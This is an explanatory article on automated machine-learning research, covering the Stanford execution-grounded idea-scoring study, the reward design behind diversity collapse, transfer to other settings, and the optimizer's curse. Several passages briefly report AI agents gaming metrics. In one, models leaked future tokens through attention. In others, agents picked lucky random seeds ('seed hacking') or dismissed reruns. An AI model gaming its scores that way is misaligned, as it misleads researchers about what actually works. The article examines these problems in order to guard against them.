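# Do research ideas selected only for measured effectiveness work beyond the benchmark that selected them?

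## How research ideas are scored by running them

Automated machine-learning research uses AI systems to propose and test changes to the methods for building and training AI models. In its most common form, a language model called the *ideator* writes down an idea, and software called the *executor* turns the idea into code, runs a small experiment and returns a score. The overall system then builds on the ideas that scored well, or trains the ideator to produce more like them. An *idea* here is a proposed change to a machine-learning method, stated in words, which many different programs could implement. A pure *effectiveness reward* depends only on an idea's measured score, not on whether the idea is new or teaches anyone something.

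The question is whether ideas selected this way also improve results on other datasets, with other models, and in much larger training runs. When a gain persists in a new setting, researchers call it *transfer*.

### One idea, from proposal to score

A neural network has many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the program measures the network's prediction error, or *loss*, on a batch of examples and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 27. *Training loss* is the loss on the text the network learns from. *Validation loss* is the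 loss on text kept out of training, and researchers care more about it because a network can memorise what it has already seen.

Since every batch is different, the weights jitter from step to step. One old idea for dealing with this is to keep a running average of the weights and to use the average, rather than the latest values, when testing the network. After each step the program computes:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

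With a decay of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The decay is a *hyperparameter*, a setting chosen before training starts. Others include the learning rate (the size of each nudge) and the batch size.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Stanford built a loop that scores research ideas by running them in a *research environment*, a fixed problem with baseline code, data, a compute budget and a metric. The problem here is to train a language model of 124 million parameters better than nanoGPT, a compact public program for training small GPT models. Each attempt gets 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and its score is 1 divided by the validation loss. Weight averaging appeared in the best training recipe from each of three idea generators.

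The executor has three parts. An implementer gives the idea and the baseline code to a code-writing model and requests ten candidate edits at once. If an edit does not fit the baseline files, the model is given the error log and tries again, at most twice, and the implementer takes the first edit that fits. A scheduler finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the modified program and uploads the results. For weight averaging, the edit is a few lines that copy the weights at the start, update the average after every step, swap the average in before validation and restore the ordinary weights afterwards. The unmodified program reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a score of 0.3072. If averaging lowered the loss to 3.240, the score would be 0.3086. A program that crashes scores 0.

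### What the system does with the score

The simplest way to use a score is *hill-climbing*, which means repeatedly proposing changes and keeping those that raise the score. In one example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch as described in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), an agent edits the training code, trains briefly, and keeps the edit only if the metric improves; without outside direction, the loop tends to settle into small refinements of the current best configuration. Designers disagree about how many edits to test at once. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) runs one experiment at a time against the current best version, because parallel experiments make it harder to tell which change caused which result. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), many candidates branch off the same current best version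 and run in parallel, and that version is replaced only after the whole round finishes.

*Evolutionary search* feeds high-scoring ideas back to the ideator to generate new variants, without changing the ideator's weights. In the Stanford loop, half of the ideas in the first round after the opening batch come from prompts that show the model earlier high-scoring ideas and ask it to combine their strengths. The other half come from prompts that show it a random sample of past ideas and ask for something completely different. In later rounds, a larger share of the ideas comes from the first kind of prompt.

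*Reinforcement learning* changes the ideator itself, by adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. A popular version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The ideator answers the same prompt many times, the executor scores every answer, and the algorithm compares each score with those of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

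Ideas with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. Suppose a group of four contains a crash (scoring 0), an idea that only matches the baseline (0.3072), the averaging idea (0.3086) and an excellent idea with a loss of 3.170 (0.3155). The group average is 0.2328. The excellent idea scores 0.0827 above that average and the one that matches the baseline scores 0.0744 above it, nine-tenths as much, so most of the reward under this particular score is for running without crashing.

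### Why researchers run ideas instead of rating them

Judging a proposal takes much less work than carrying it out, and most early evaluations of machine-generated ideas relied on some judgement of the written text. In one large comparison, experts judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out such ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea within the researcher's preferred topics, either from a human expert (19 projects) or from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 projects). Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where an idea came from. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers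 wrote 181 reviews, using much the same ten-point scales that other experts had used for the written proposals.

| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

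After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones, because the difference after execution is statistically significant on most measures if each review counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. Scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores after it, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative.

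Part of the drop came from overambitious plans. The researchers replaced the human evaluations promised in six AI proposals with automatic ones, though leaving those six out did not change the result. More of the drop seems to have come from reviewers judging proposals without results, since many assumed that the method would work. The study covered only 43 projects, all on techniques for prompting language models, but it gives a good reason to distrust a rating that nobody has checked by experiment.

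When reviewers saw the finished projects, they noticed missing baselines, high running costs and poor generalisability, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. An effectiveness reward uses only the measured result of the experiment, so it leaves out the rest of the reviewers' judgement.

### Why the experiments are small

A small run on eight GPUs for 25 minutes uses 3.3 GPU-hours. At the price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), one run would cost $5 to $10, and a round of 128 would cost roughly $640 to $1,280. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Epoch AI estimates in Dror Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which would pay for tens of millions of small runs.

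The gap in computation is about as wide. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, the small run performs roughly 2 to 4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times numbers that put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27. So a frontier run uses very roughly 25 million to 500 million times as much computation as the experiment that might have suggested one of its methods.

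No laboratory can try every idea at full size, and laboratories want to identify bad ideas before a full-sized run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic calls experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. OpenAI's spending fits this. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest covered experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research.

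### Five senses in which an idea can generalise

"It generalises" can mean several things, and they differ in how much of the original experiment a retest leaves in place.

| The gain holds for | What the retest changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Starting weights, order of the data | Code, scoring examples, dataset, model, scale |
| Fresh test data | The examples used for scoring | Code, source of the data, model, scale |
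| A fresh implementation | The program, written anew from the idea's wording | Dataset, model, scale |
| Another dataset or model | The text, the task or the network | Rough size of the run |
| A larger scale | Parameters, data or compute | The idea |

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it makes the same code end at a slightly different loss, so a small gain may be luck. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes this problem worse, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Its rules, on the *modded nanogpt* page, require enough repeated runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents made about 10,000 runs on a related track of the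 contest, where the aim is to reach the target in as few steps as possible. One agent logged a candidate at 3,025 steps, dismissed a retry with new seeds as a lottery, and marked the candidate as blocked by the noise floor.

A gain can hold up across new seeds and still depend on the examples used for scoring. The best training recipe that Claude 4.5 Sonnet found in the Stanford loop cuts weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, from 0.1170 to 0.0210 at 59.65% of the way through training. Values this precise come from running many trials against one validation set. Rerunning the recipe with other seeds would score it on the same text, so only a test on unseen text could show whether 59.65% suits language modelling in general or just that validation set.

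Testing on fresh data can't establish whether the idea itself works, because the gain may come from the code. While Si and colleagues were developing their environment, models several times changed the attention mechanism (the part of a network that lets each token draw on others) so that future tokens leaked into the prediction. A program with such a leak would score well with any seed and on any new text, but a clean implementation of the same idea would lose the advantage. The researchers prevented this by making the final test predict one token at a time. Implementations without such a leak also vary. The three ideators' best recipes contain three versions of weight averaging, one with a decay of 0.999, one with a decay that rises gradually to 0.9992, and one with a decay of 0.9995 and a correction for the early steps. Sometimes whether an idea gets a score at all depends on which model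 writes the code. In the Stanford study's other environment, which trains a model to solve mathematics problems, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Sonnet wrote the code, and 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it.

Other ideas could easily be reimplemented in different code but make sense only for one kind of data. One proposal in the mathematics environment gives the model a bonus for correct answers with more reasoning steps, which it counts by looking for words such as "therefore" and for equals signs. There would be little to count in a task without equations. The proposal scored 65.6% against a baseline of 48.0%, but its code also changed the learning rate and the training objective, so the improvement may not have come from the bonus.

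Ideas that help in short training runs may also fail to help in larger ones. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a ten-hour session of five-minute training runs in which the largest single gain came from halving the batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, which would probably help on many kinds of text. But a run that lasts for weeks has time for plenty of updates, and thousands of chips working in parallel need large batches to stay busy. Weight averaging has a less obvious version of the same problem, because a decay of 0.999 covers about a thousand steps, which is a large part of a short run but a tiny part of a long one.

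Some gains carry over to much larger models. Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning errors into weight updates) that came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, later helped train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. But Muon is only one case, and people invented it, so it is little evidence of how often ideas proposed by a machine and selected only by score will carry over. Si and colleagues write that their procedure did not test for this, and that their best ideas may not work at larger scales or on other datasets.

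## The Stanford experiment that rewarded effectiveness alone

Si and colleagues let their ideators propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, and judged the ideas only by their measured score. They tried using that score in evolutionary search and in reinforcement learning, which had very different effects on the ideas.

### The two training problems

The nanoGPT environment described above uses FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The mathematics environment concerns *post-training*, the stage in which developers adapt a model that can already predict text to a more specific job. Its baseline program uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve competition problems from a dataset called MATH. GRPO is the method that ideas are meant to improve in this environment, and the study also uses it later to train an ideator.

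Each mathematics run has one GPU and a fixed amount of time. The program periodically tests the model on validation problems during training, and the run's score is the highest accuracy from any of those tests. The unmodified program scores 48.0%.

In both environments, the researchers tried to keep the ideators from tampering with the scoring. They froze the evaluation settings for nanoGPT and kept the validation code for mathematics in a separate file that the executor could neither open nor change. Yang (2026) calls the resulting metrics "unhackable" in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that restates the study. These precautions stop a program from changing its own score, but they can't stop an idea from suiting one set of validation problems unusually well.

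### How often an idea produced a usable score

Before any search, the researchers tested whether the executor could turn most ideas into working experiments. They took 50 ideas each from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and had each model write the code for its own ideas. At least nine in ten of the nanoGPT ideas from the two Claude models ran to a valid result. GPT-5's ideas failed more often. Most failures came from complicated code changes or from attempts to use software packages missing from the environment.

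Some of these first ideas already beat the baselines, although the models had seen no results. In mathematics, the best of Sonnet's 50 ideas reached 60.4%, which was 12.4 percentage points above the baseline and more than half of the 21.4 points that the full search eventually gained. In nanoGPT, the best idea came from Opus and lowered the loss from the baseline's 3.255 to 3.237, about a sixth of the eventual improvement.

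### Ten rounds of search

The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round in mathematics and 80 in nanoGPT. It chose past successes for the ideator to combine, counting an idea as a success if it beat the unmodified program, even if it did not beat the best idea so far.

| | Mathematics accuracy | Minutes to reach a nanoGPT loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified program | 48.0% | 35.9 |
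| Best recipe from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 |

The human result in mathematics is the best score from a Stanford graduate course on language models, where students competed on the same problem with the same time limit. The search beat that score by 0.6 points, which is too little to conclude much from because both scores are the best of many attempts. The human result in nanoGPT is the public speedrun record, which was about 2.1 minutes in December 2025. That record is about 17 times as fast as the baseline, while the search reached 1.8 times the baseline's speed.

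The timing figures come from a separate run of the best recipe on eight H100 GPUs, because the search scored recipes by their loss after 25 minutes, not by time. The figures don't quite fit the search scores, since a baseline that reaches a loss of 3.255 in 25 minutes should not need 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28, an easier target. The most likely explanation is that the search used faster chips than the timing run. In that case, the comparison between 19.7 and 35.9 minutes would still hold.

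Feedback from earlier rounds helped. Si and colleagues compared the first three rounds of GPT-5's nanoGPT search with drawing 80, 160 and 240 ideas from GPT-5 without showing it any results, and the search did much better from its second batch onwards. But only Opus kept finding better ideas throughout. Its best nanoGPT recipe, with a loss of 3.1407, came in the last round. Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet produced the winning mathematics recipe in its third batch, and none of the 350 ideas that followed improved on it.

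### Tuning and invention

A language-model judge classified every idea as either hyperparameter, meaning it only changes settings that the baseline program already has, or algorithmic, meaning it needs new code.

| Problem and ideator | Share of hyperparameter ideas | Average score: hyperparameter / algorithmic | Best score: hyperparameter / algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% / 44.5% | 50.2% / 60.0% |
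| Mathematics, Sonnet | 41.1% | 48.4% / 45.0% | 69.4% / 67.4% |
| Mathematics, Opus | 3.7% | 44.4% / 46.5% | 50.4% / 61.6% |
| nanoGPT loss, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 / 3.894 | 3.195 / 3.170 |
| nanoGPT loss, Sonnet | 31.3% | 3.251 / 3.679 | 3.208 / 3.208 |
| nanoGPT loss, Opus | 8.7% | 3.329 / 3.419 | 3.147 / 3.141 |

Most of the ideas were algorithmic, and so were the best ones from GPT-5 and Opus. But in nanoGPT, where lower scores are better, algorithmic ideas did worse on average than hyperparameter ideas for all three models, and much worse for GPT-5 and Sonnet. In mathematics, almost every average was below the unmodified program's score of 48.0%. The typical idea reduced performance, even though the search favoured good ones, and the gains came from a few ideas.

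### What the winning recipes contained

The mathematics winner removed something from GRPO. After the model has written a batch of answers, a training program may update the weights several times using the same answers, and with each update the answers become a less accurate sample of what the model would now write. Standard GRPO corrects for this with a ratio, the probability that the current model gives to a token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. It also clips the ratio, in this program to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a single batch can't push the model too far:

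standard objective = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

plain policy gradient = log(probability of the token) × advantage

In Sonnet's runs, the plain version, which still subtracts the group's average reward but has no ratio or clipping, scored better. Sonnet based every later round on that result and reached 69.4% by tuning the settings precisely. The baseline program already included the plain version as an option. Sonnet's code edits change one setting from "grpo_clip" to "reinforce_with_baseline", and many also triple the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003.

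Si and colleagues claim only that plain policy gradient beat standard GRPO in this particular setup. The result probably depends on the setup, because the correction matters more when a program reuses each batch of answers many times, and clipping protects against instability that may take a long run to appear. The published script goes through only 20 rounds of writing and grading answers and stops after two hours at the latest. A faster rule with fewer safeguards has an advantage in such a short run, but someone training a larger model for weeks might well want the correction and clipping.

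In nanoGPT, Opus won with a bundle of about a dozen changes:

- It replaced the feed-forward layers (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) with a wider, gated version.
- It added shortcuts that carry a layer's output forward by four and by eight layers, with adjustable strengths that start at 0.52 and 0.31.
- It gave the model separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them, where the baseline shares one table.
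- It raised the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.00168, cut weight decay from 0.1 to 0.065 and shortened the warm-up from 256 steps to 173.
- It added weight averaging with a decay of 0.999.

Some of these changes make the model bigger. A standard 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With those dimensions, the second token table adds about 39 million parameters and the wider feed-forward layers add about 50 million, so the winning recipe would train a model of roughly 210 million parameters. The rules allowed this because the environment limits training time, not model size. Part of the gain may therefore come from a larger model making better use of the 25 minutes. That is useful to know for this time limit and these chips, but it is of little help when the developer has already chosen the model's size.

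Testing several changes as a bundle also doesn't show which of them lowered the loss. Si and colleagues list several simpler ideas from Opus that each change one thing, and these gained far less. The best of them lets the model learn how strongly each attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel) contributes to the output, and it lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.2386. Letting the model learn how strongly each layer contributes lowered it to 3.2517. The full bundle's improvement of 0.114 is about seven times the larger of these gains and more than thirty times the smaller. No published experiment removes the bundle's parts one at a time, so nobody knows which are worth trying at a larger scale.

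### Scores that did not measure the idea

The same problem affects ideas that sound more original. One of Sonnet's proposals gives the model a "mathematical working memory", a store of useful facts from earlier problems. The code collects formulas and sentences that begin with words such as "Therefore" from correct answers and pastes a few of them above later problems. The proposal scored 58.0%, ten points above the baseline, but it also switched to the plain policy gradient and raised the learning rate. Those two changes, once tuned, had scored 69.4% without the working memory. Since the search compared each idea with the original program, it would still have recorded the working memory as a success and made it available for new variants.

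Another proposal aims to teach robustness by rewording problems, for instance by renaming their variables. The code that Si and colleagues published replaces the letter everywhere in the text, so changing the variable *t* to *u* turns "Find the value" into "Find uhe value". This program scored 56.2%, again with the plain policy gradient and a higher learning rate. Its score is not evidence that rewording helps, because the misspellings may have done some harm that those two changes offset.

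Coding errors can also make an idea look ineffective. Sonnet once suggested using attention to find the words in a problem that contributed most to a correct answer, then training harder on those words. The program measures a token's importance by adding up its attention weights over all the tokens it can attend to. These weights always add up to 1, so every token is rated equally important and the program doubles the loss for all of them. The optimizer largely cancels out that change. The run scored 45.2%, a little below the baseline. Because the program never singled out the important words, the run didn't test the idea, but anyone reading the results would conclude that it had failed.

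Si and colleagues also noticed that some proposals closely resembled papers that human researchers had published in the previous three months, and they took this as a sign that such systems could support work at the frontier. They give two examples, both of which did poorly under the reward. Opus proposed mixing the previous two or three tokens into each token before the attention step, much like the "canon layers" that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu described in 2025, but the executor could not get it to run. Sonnet proposed a bonus for answers that differ from the other answers to the same problem, and its program scored 19.2%. The code gives that bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so GRPO trains the model to give unusual answers.

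A recipe that reaches 69.4% still trains a better model on this problem within the time limit, however it is described. But a researcher who wants to reuse an idea elsewhere usually starts from the description, and the description and the score can each be a poor guide to the other.

### Training the ideator on its own results

For the reinforcement-learning experiments, the researchers used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the ideator. They always gave it the same prompt, which contained the baseline code and asked for an improvement. In each round, the model produced 256 ideas for mathematics or 128 for nanoGPT, and the executor ran them all in parallel on up to 1,024 GPUs.

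| | First round | Last round | Unmodified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average reward (40 rounds) | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| nanoGPT, average reward (68 rounds) | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average score rose in both environments, but the best score in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues regard the best score as the one that matters, because one idea that clearly beats the baseline is more useful to research than many safe ones.

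The averages include zeros from failed runs, and even at the end of training they were lower than the reward for submitting the baseline program unchanged every time (last column). Si and colleagues describe the nanoGPT result as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those numbers are 1 divided by the average rewards, zeros included, and no typical run had such a loss. If every run that finished scored about the same as the baseline, the rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of runs that finished rose from 63% to 80%. Fewer failures could therefore explain the whole improvement, even if the ideas got no better.

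The ideator's behaviour fits that explanation. The model writes out its reasoning before stating an idea, and this reasoning quickly became shorter during training while the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning were consistently less likely to run than the 30% with the shortest. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement, and that the reward therefore favoured shorter reasoning.

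The ideas also became more alike, which is known as *diversity collapse*. In nanoGPT, two simple proposals came to dominate. One was weight averaging. The other was to replace RMSNorm, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, with LayerNorm, which does the same but also subtracts their average. These two proposals made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by round 68.

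Weight averaging is a good idea, but repeating the same two proposals every round yields nothing new. The researchers tried three remedies in the mathematics environment: showing the ideator examples from the previous round, rewarding it for longer output, and penalising similarity to earlier ideas. Rewarding length did stop the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. They ended all three attempts early after seeing no clear gain.

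### Why a safe tweak earns more than an ambitious idea

The nanoGPT reward explains much of the collapse. The best idea in the study gets a reward of 1 ÷ 3.1407 = 0.3184, which is 0.0112 more than the unmodified program's 0.3072. A crash gets 0, so it loses about 27 times as much reward as the best idea gains.

An example with two kinds of proposal and invented success rates shows how this affects an ideator. The safe tweak runs 95% of the time and barely improves the loss. The ambitious idea runs only 40% of the time, but when it does, it matches the best result anyone in the study obtained.

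| | Chance of running | Loss if it runs | Score if it runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tweak | 95% | 3.2500 | 0.3077 | 0.2923 |
| Ambitious idea | 40% | 3.1407 | 0.3184 | 0.1274 |

The safe tweak earns more than twice as much reward on average, so reinforcement learning will favour it. The ambitious idea would need to run about 92% of the time to match that average. If its chance of running stayed at 40%, it would have to reach a loss of about 1.37, which means giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 4, compared with about 1 in 26 for the baseline. No change to a 25-minute training run could achieve that. These numbers also overstate how well ambitious ideas do, because many of the real ones ran without trouble and still made the model worse.

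Multiplying all the scores by a constant would change nothing, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. The gap between a crash's score and the baseline does matter. If a failed run received the same 0.3072 as the unmodified program, the safe tweak would gain 0.00045 on average and the ambitious idea 0.0045, ten times as much. Si and colleagues did not try this remedy. It would weaken the incentive for the ideator to propose things that the executor can build, because crashing would no longer lower the score.

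The reward can't be the whole explanation, though. In mathematics the score is the accuracy itself, so a failure loses 0.480 and the best idea gains 0.214, a ratio of about 2 to 1. That is far milder than in nanoGPT, yet the reasoning still became shorter and the best score didn't rise. The reward also favors safe tweaks in mathematics, because an idea that scores 69.4% would need to run about two-thirds of the time to match the average reward of one that scores 49% and runs 95% of the time. The ideator may also have lacked better ideas for training to reinforce. Si and colleagues mention the original model's lack of diversity and the absence of any incentive to explore as possible causes.

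Evolutionary search used the same scores but wasn't affected in the same way. Reinforcement learning responds to how well a kind of idea does on average, while search can build on its best results. A crashed program takes up only one place in a batch of 80, and a single excellent idea can shape all the later rounds, however many others fail. The comparison isn't clean, because the search used much stronger models to generate ideas. But it suggests that an effectiveness reward can produce quite different research depending on how the system handles failures.

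### The missing transfer test

No experiment in the study tests an idea on another dataset, another model or a larger training run. The closest is the timing run on H100s, which measures how quickly the recipe reaches a loss of 3.28 rather than how low the loss gets in 25 minutes. The text, recipe and small network are the same, so the run shows only that the recipe is good at two versions of one task.

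Si and colleagues name this as the first limitation of their work. They recommend that future studies explicitly test whether ideas generalise and scale up, and perhaps make that part of what the system optimises. They also list rewarding only effectiveness as a limitation, and suggest that novelty and interestingness could complement it if someone finds a way to compute them. They presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Their abstract again mentioned no transfer test, and they wrote in their summary for lay readers that consistently generating genuinely novel ideas is an open challenge.

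In the thesis, Yang writes that the search finds better settings and algorithmic improvements but has so far found no fundamentally new methods. Yang argues that AI systems can now clearly generate ideas, but that it is still uncertain whether they can generate good ones that "generalize beyond narrow benchmarks". Yang also describes the approach as brute force, in which AI makes up for weaker ideas by producing many more of them. That makes the missing test more important, because the more ideas a system tries against one benchmark, the more chances it has to find something that suits only that benchmark.

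So the study leaves open whether its ideas transfer, and its results are mixed. The best recipe from every ideator used weight averaging, which is mildly encouraging for that idea, and it is simple enough to try anywhere. A warm-up of exactly 173 steps seems less likely to transfer. A first test could have used relatively little compute. At 3.3 GPU-hours per run, one ideator's nanoGPT search of 800 ideas takes up to about 2,700 GPU-hours. Rerunning the ten best recipes with ten times the compute would have taken about 330 GPU-hours, an eighth of that maximum.

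## Why the best score overstates the idea behind it

If someone repeated a winning experiment with the same data and the same kind of model, the score would probably fall. Every score combines a real effect with luck, and a system that keeps the best of several hundred scores tends to keep the lucky ones.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions of all kinds. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. This is true even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

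In the simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. The overstatement grows to about two standard deviations with 30 options and about three with 500. It shrinks when the true values lie far apart, because then the truly best option usually gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated figures for that case, but the pattern remained.

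### How much of a winning score is real

Research ideas do differ in value, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. Call an idea's true gain the average improvement it would show over endless repetitions. Suppose that true gains follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each experiment adds independent normal noise with variance σ²:

score = true gain + noise

The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and real differences between ideas account for τ² of it. For normal distributions, the best estimate of the true gain is the score multiplied by the covariance of gain and score (which is τ²) and divided by the variance of the score:

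expected true gain = score × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

This also holds for the winner, because once its score is known, the lower scores of the other ideas give no further information about how lucky it was.

With 500 ideas, τ = 0.5 accuracy points and σ = 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12 points. The highest of 500 scores is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.4 points. Its expected true gain is only a fifth of that (0.25 ÷ 1.25), or about 0.7 points.

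The typical idea in the Stanford mathematics environment made the model worse, so assuming a mean of zero is optimistic. If the average idea in this example lowered the score by one point, the winner would appear to beat the baseline by 2.4 points but would really be about 0.3 points below it.

A lucky winner also makes it harder for better ideas to replace it. Hill-climbing compares each new idea with the winner's recorded gain of 3.4 points rather than its true gain of 0.7. An idea with a true gain of 1.5 points, about twice the winner's, would need another 1.9 points of luck to replace it, which happens about 3% of the time. Rerunning the current best version before each comparison would avoid this.

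Large gains are much less likely to be luck. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a speedrunner's account of work on a record, reports noise in the loss of about 0.0014 with eight runs per idea. If that figure describes the average of the eight, the noise in a single run is about 0.004, and the luckiest of 800 worthless ideas would seem to lower the loss by about 0.013. Opus's best recipe in the Stanford search lowered it by 0.114, far too much to be luck if the two programs are similarly noisy. But one of Opus's simpler ideas, letting the model learn how strongly each layer contributes, lowered it by only 0.0033, which could easily be chance.

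### More runs or more ideas

Averaging several runs of each idea reduces the noise. With four runs for each of the 500 ideas, the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The winner now scores only about 2.1 points, but half of that is real, so it is worth about 1.1, which is more than the winner chosen from single runs is worth.

That costs 2,000 runs instead of 500. Spending the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different ideas would produce a more impressive winner, with a score of about 3.8, but its expected true gain would be just under 0.8. Repetition also helps when the budget stays at 500 runs:

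| Ideas tried | Runs per idea | Winner's average score | Winner's expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 125 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The best split depends on how noisy the experiments are. If σ were much smaller than τ, a single run would rank the ideas well enough, and the budget would be better spent on trying more ideas.

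Researchers can do better still by repeating only the promising ideas. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, each idea gets one run, which is enough to reject about a third of them, and most of the others then get eight. In the example above, running 400 ideas once and then giving the top ten another ten runs each also takes 500 runs. The final winner is worth about 1.1 points, as much as when every idea gets four runs, but finding it takes a quarter as many runs. Picking the best of those ten again favors lucky results, though among fewer ideas, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's gain needs a further set of runs.

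When ideas have had different numbers of runs, the one with the highest score may not have the highest expected true gain. With the same τ and σ, an idea that scored 3.0 in one run has an expected true gain of 0.6, while an idea that averaged 2.0 over four runs has an expected true gain of 1.0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains the general remedy of shrinking every estimate towards the average before choosing. If the assumed averages and variances are right, this makes the expected disappointment zero.

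### Picking a lucky seed

An agent can also raise its score without a new idea, by rerunning the same code with different random seeds and reporting the best result. The best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.004, that would look like a reduction in loss of about 0.007. Anthropic's Claude-based research agents have tried this.

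Contest organisers have rules against it. Prime Intellect says a result on the speedrun's optimizer track must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking". *modded nanogpt* requires p < 0.01 for the main speedrun, so a recipe that truly misses the target would pass less than 1% of the time. For OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, the *record submissions* page requires a gain of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of the losses above) over the current leader, with evidence at p < 0.01.

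A significance test of this kind assumes one planned comparison. If an agent tests 500 recipes that all fall just short of the target, about five may pass by luck. After choosing a recipe, the agent therefore has to do the final test with new runs and report all of them.

In mathematics, Si and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached in any test, which favors lucky results. The baseline was scored the same way, so most of this advantage cancels out in the comparison. But a method whose accuracy fluctuates gains more from this rule than one that improves steadily.

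### Using one validation set again and again

New seeds leave the validation examples unchanged, so they can't remove all of the luck. If half of the noise variance in the 500-idea example came from the choice of examples, four runs per idea would reduce the total only from 1 to 0.625. The winner would then be worth about 0.8 points instead of 1.1. Reducing the noise from the examples would take more examples, or new ones.

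The best score overstates an idea even more when the search learns from its own results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of false improvements: picking the best of several candidates in each round, repeating the test over many rounds, and basing later candidates on earlier results from the same examples. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two by counting the tests. They fail for the third because they assume that the test examples did not influence the candidate's design.

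In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to limit the damage by limiting what the search learns about the validation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a simple version of the theorem. Suppose that the validation results can influence the final model only by selecting one of *M* descriptions, all fixed in advance. With *n* validation examples and scores between 0 and 1, the following holds for every description at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

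difference between validation score and true score ≤ √( ln(2*M* ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n* )

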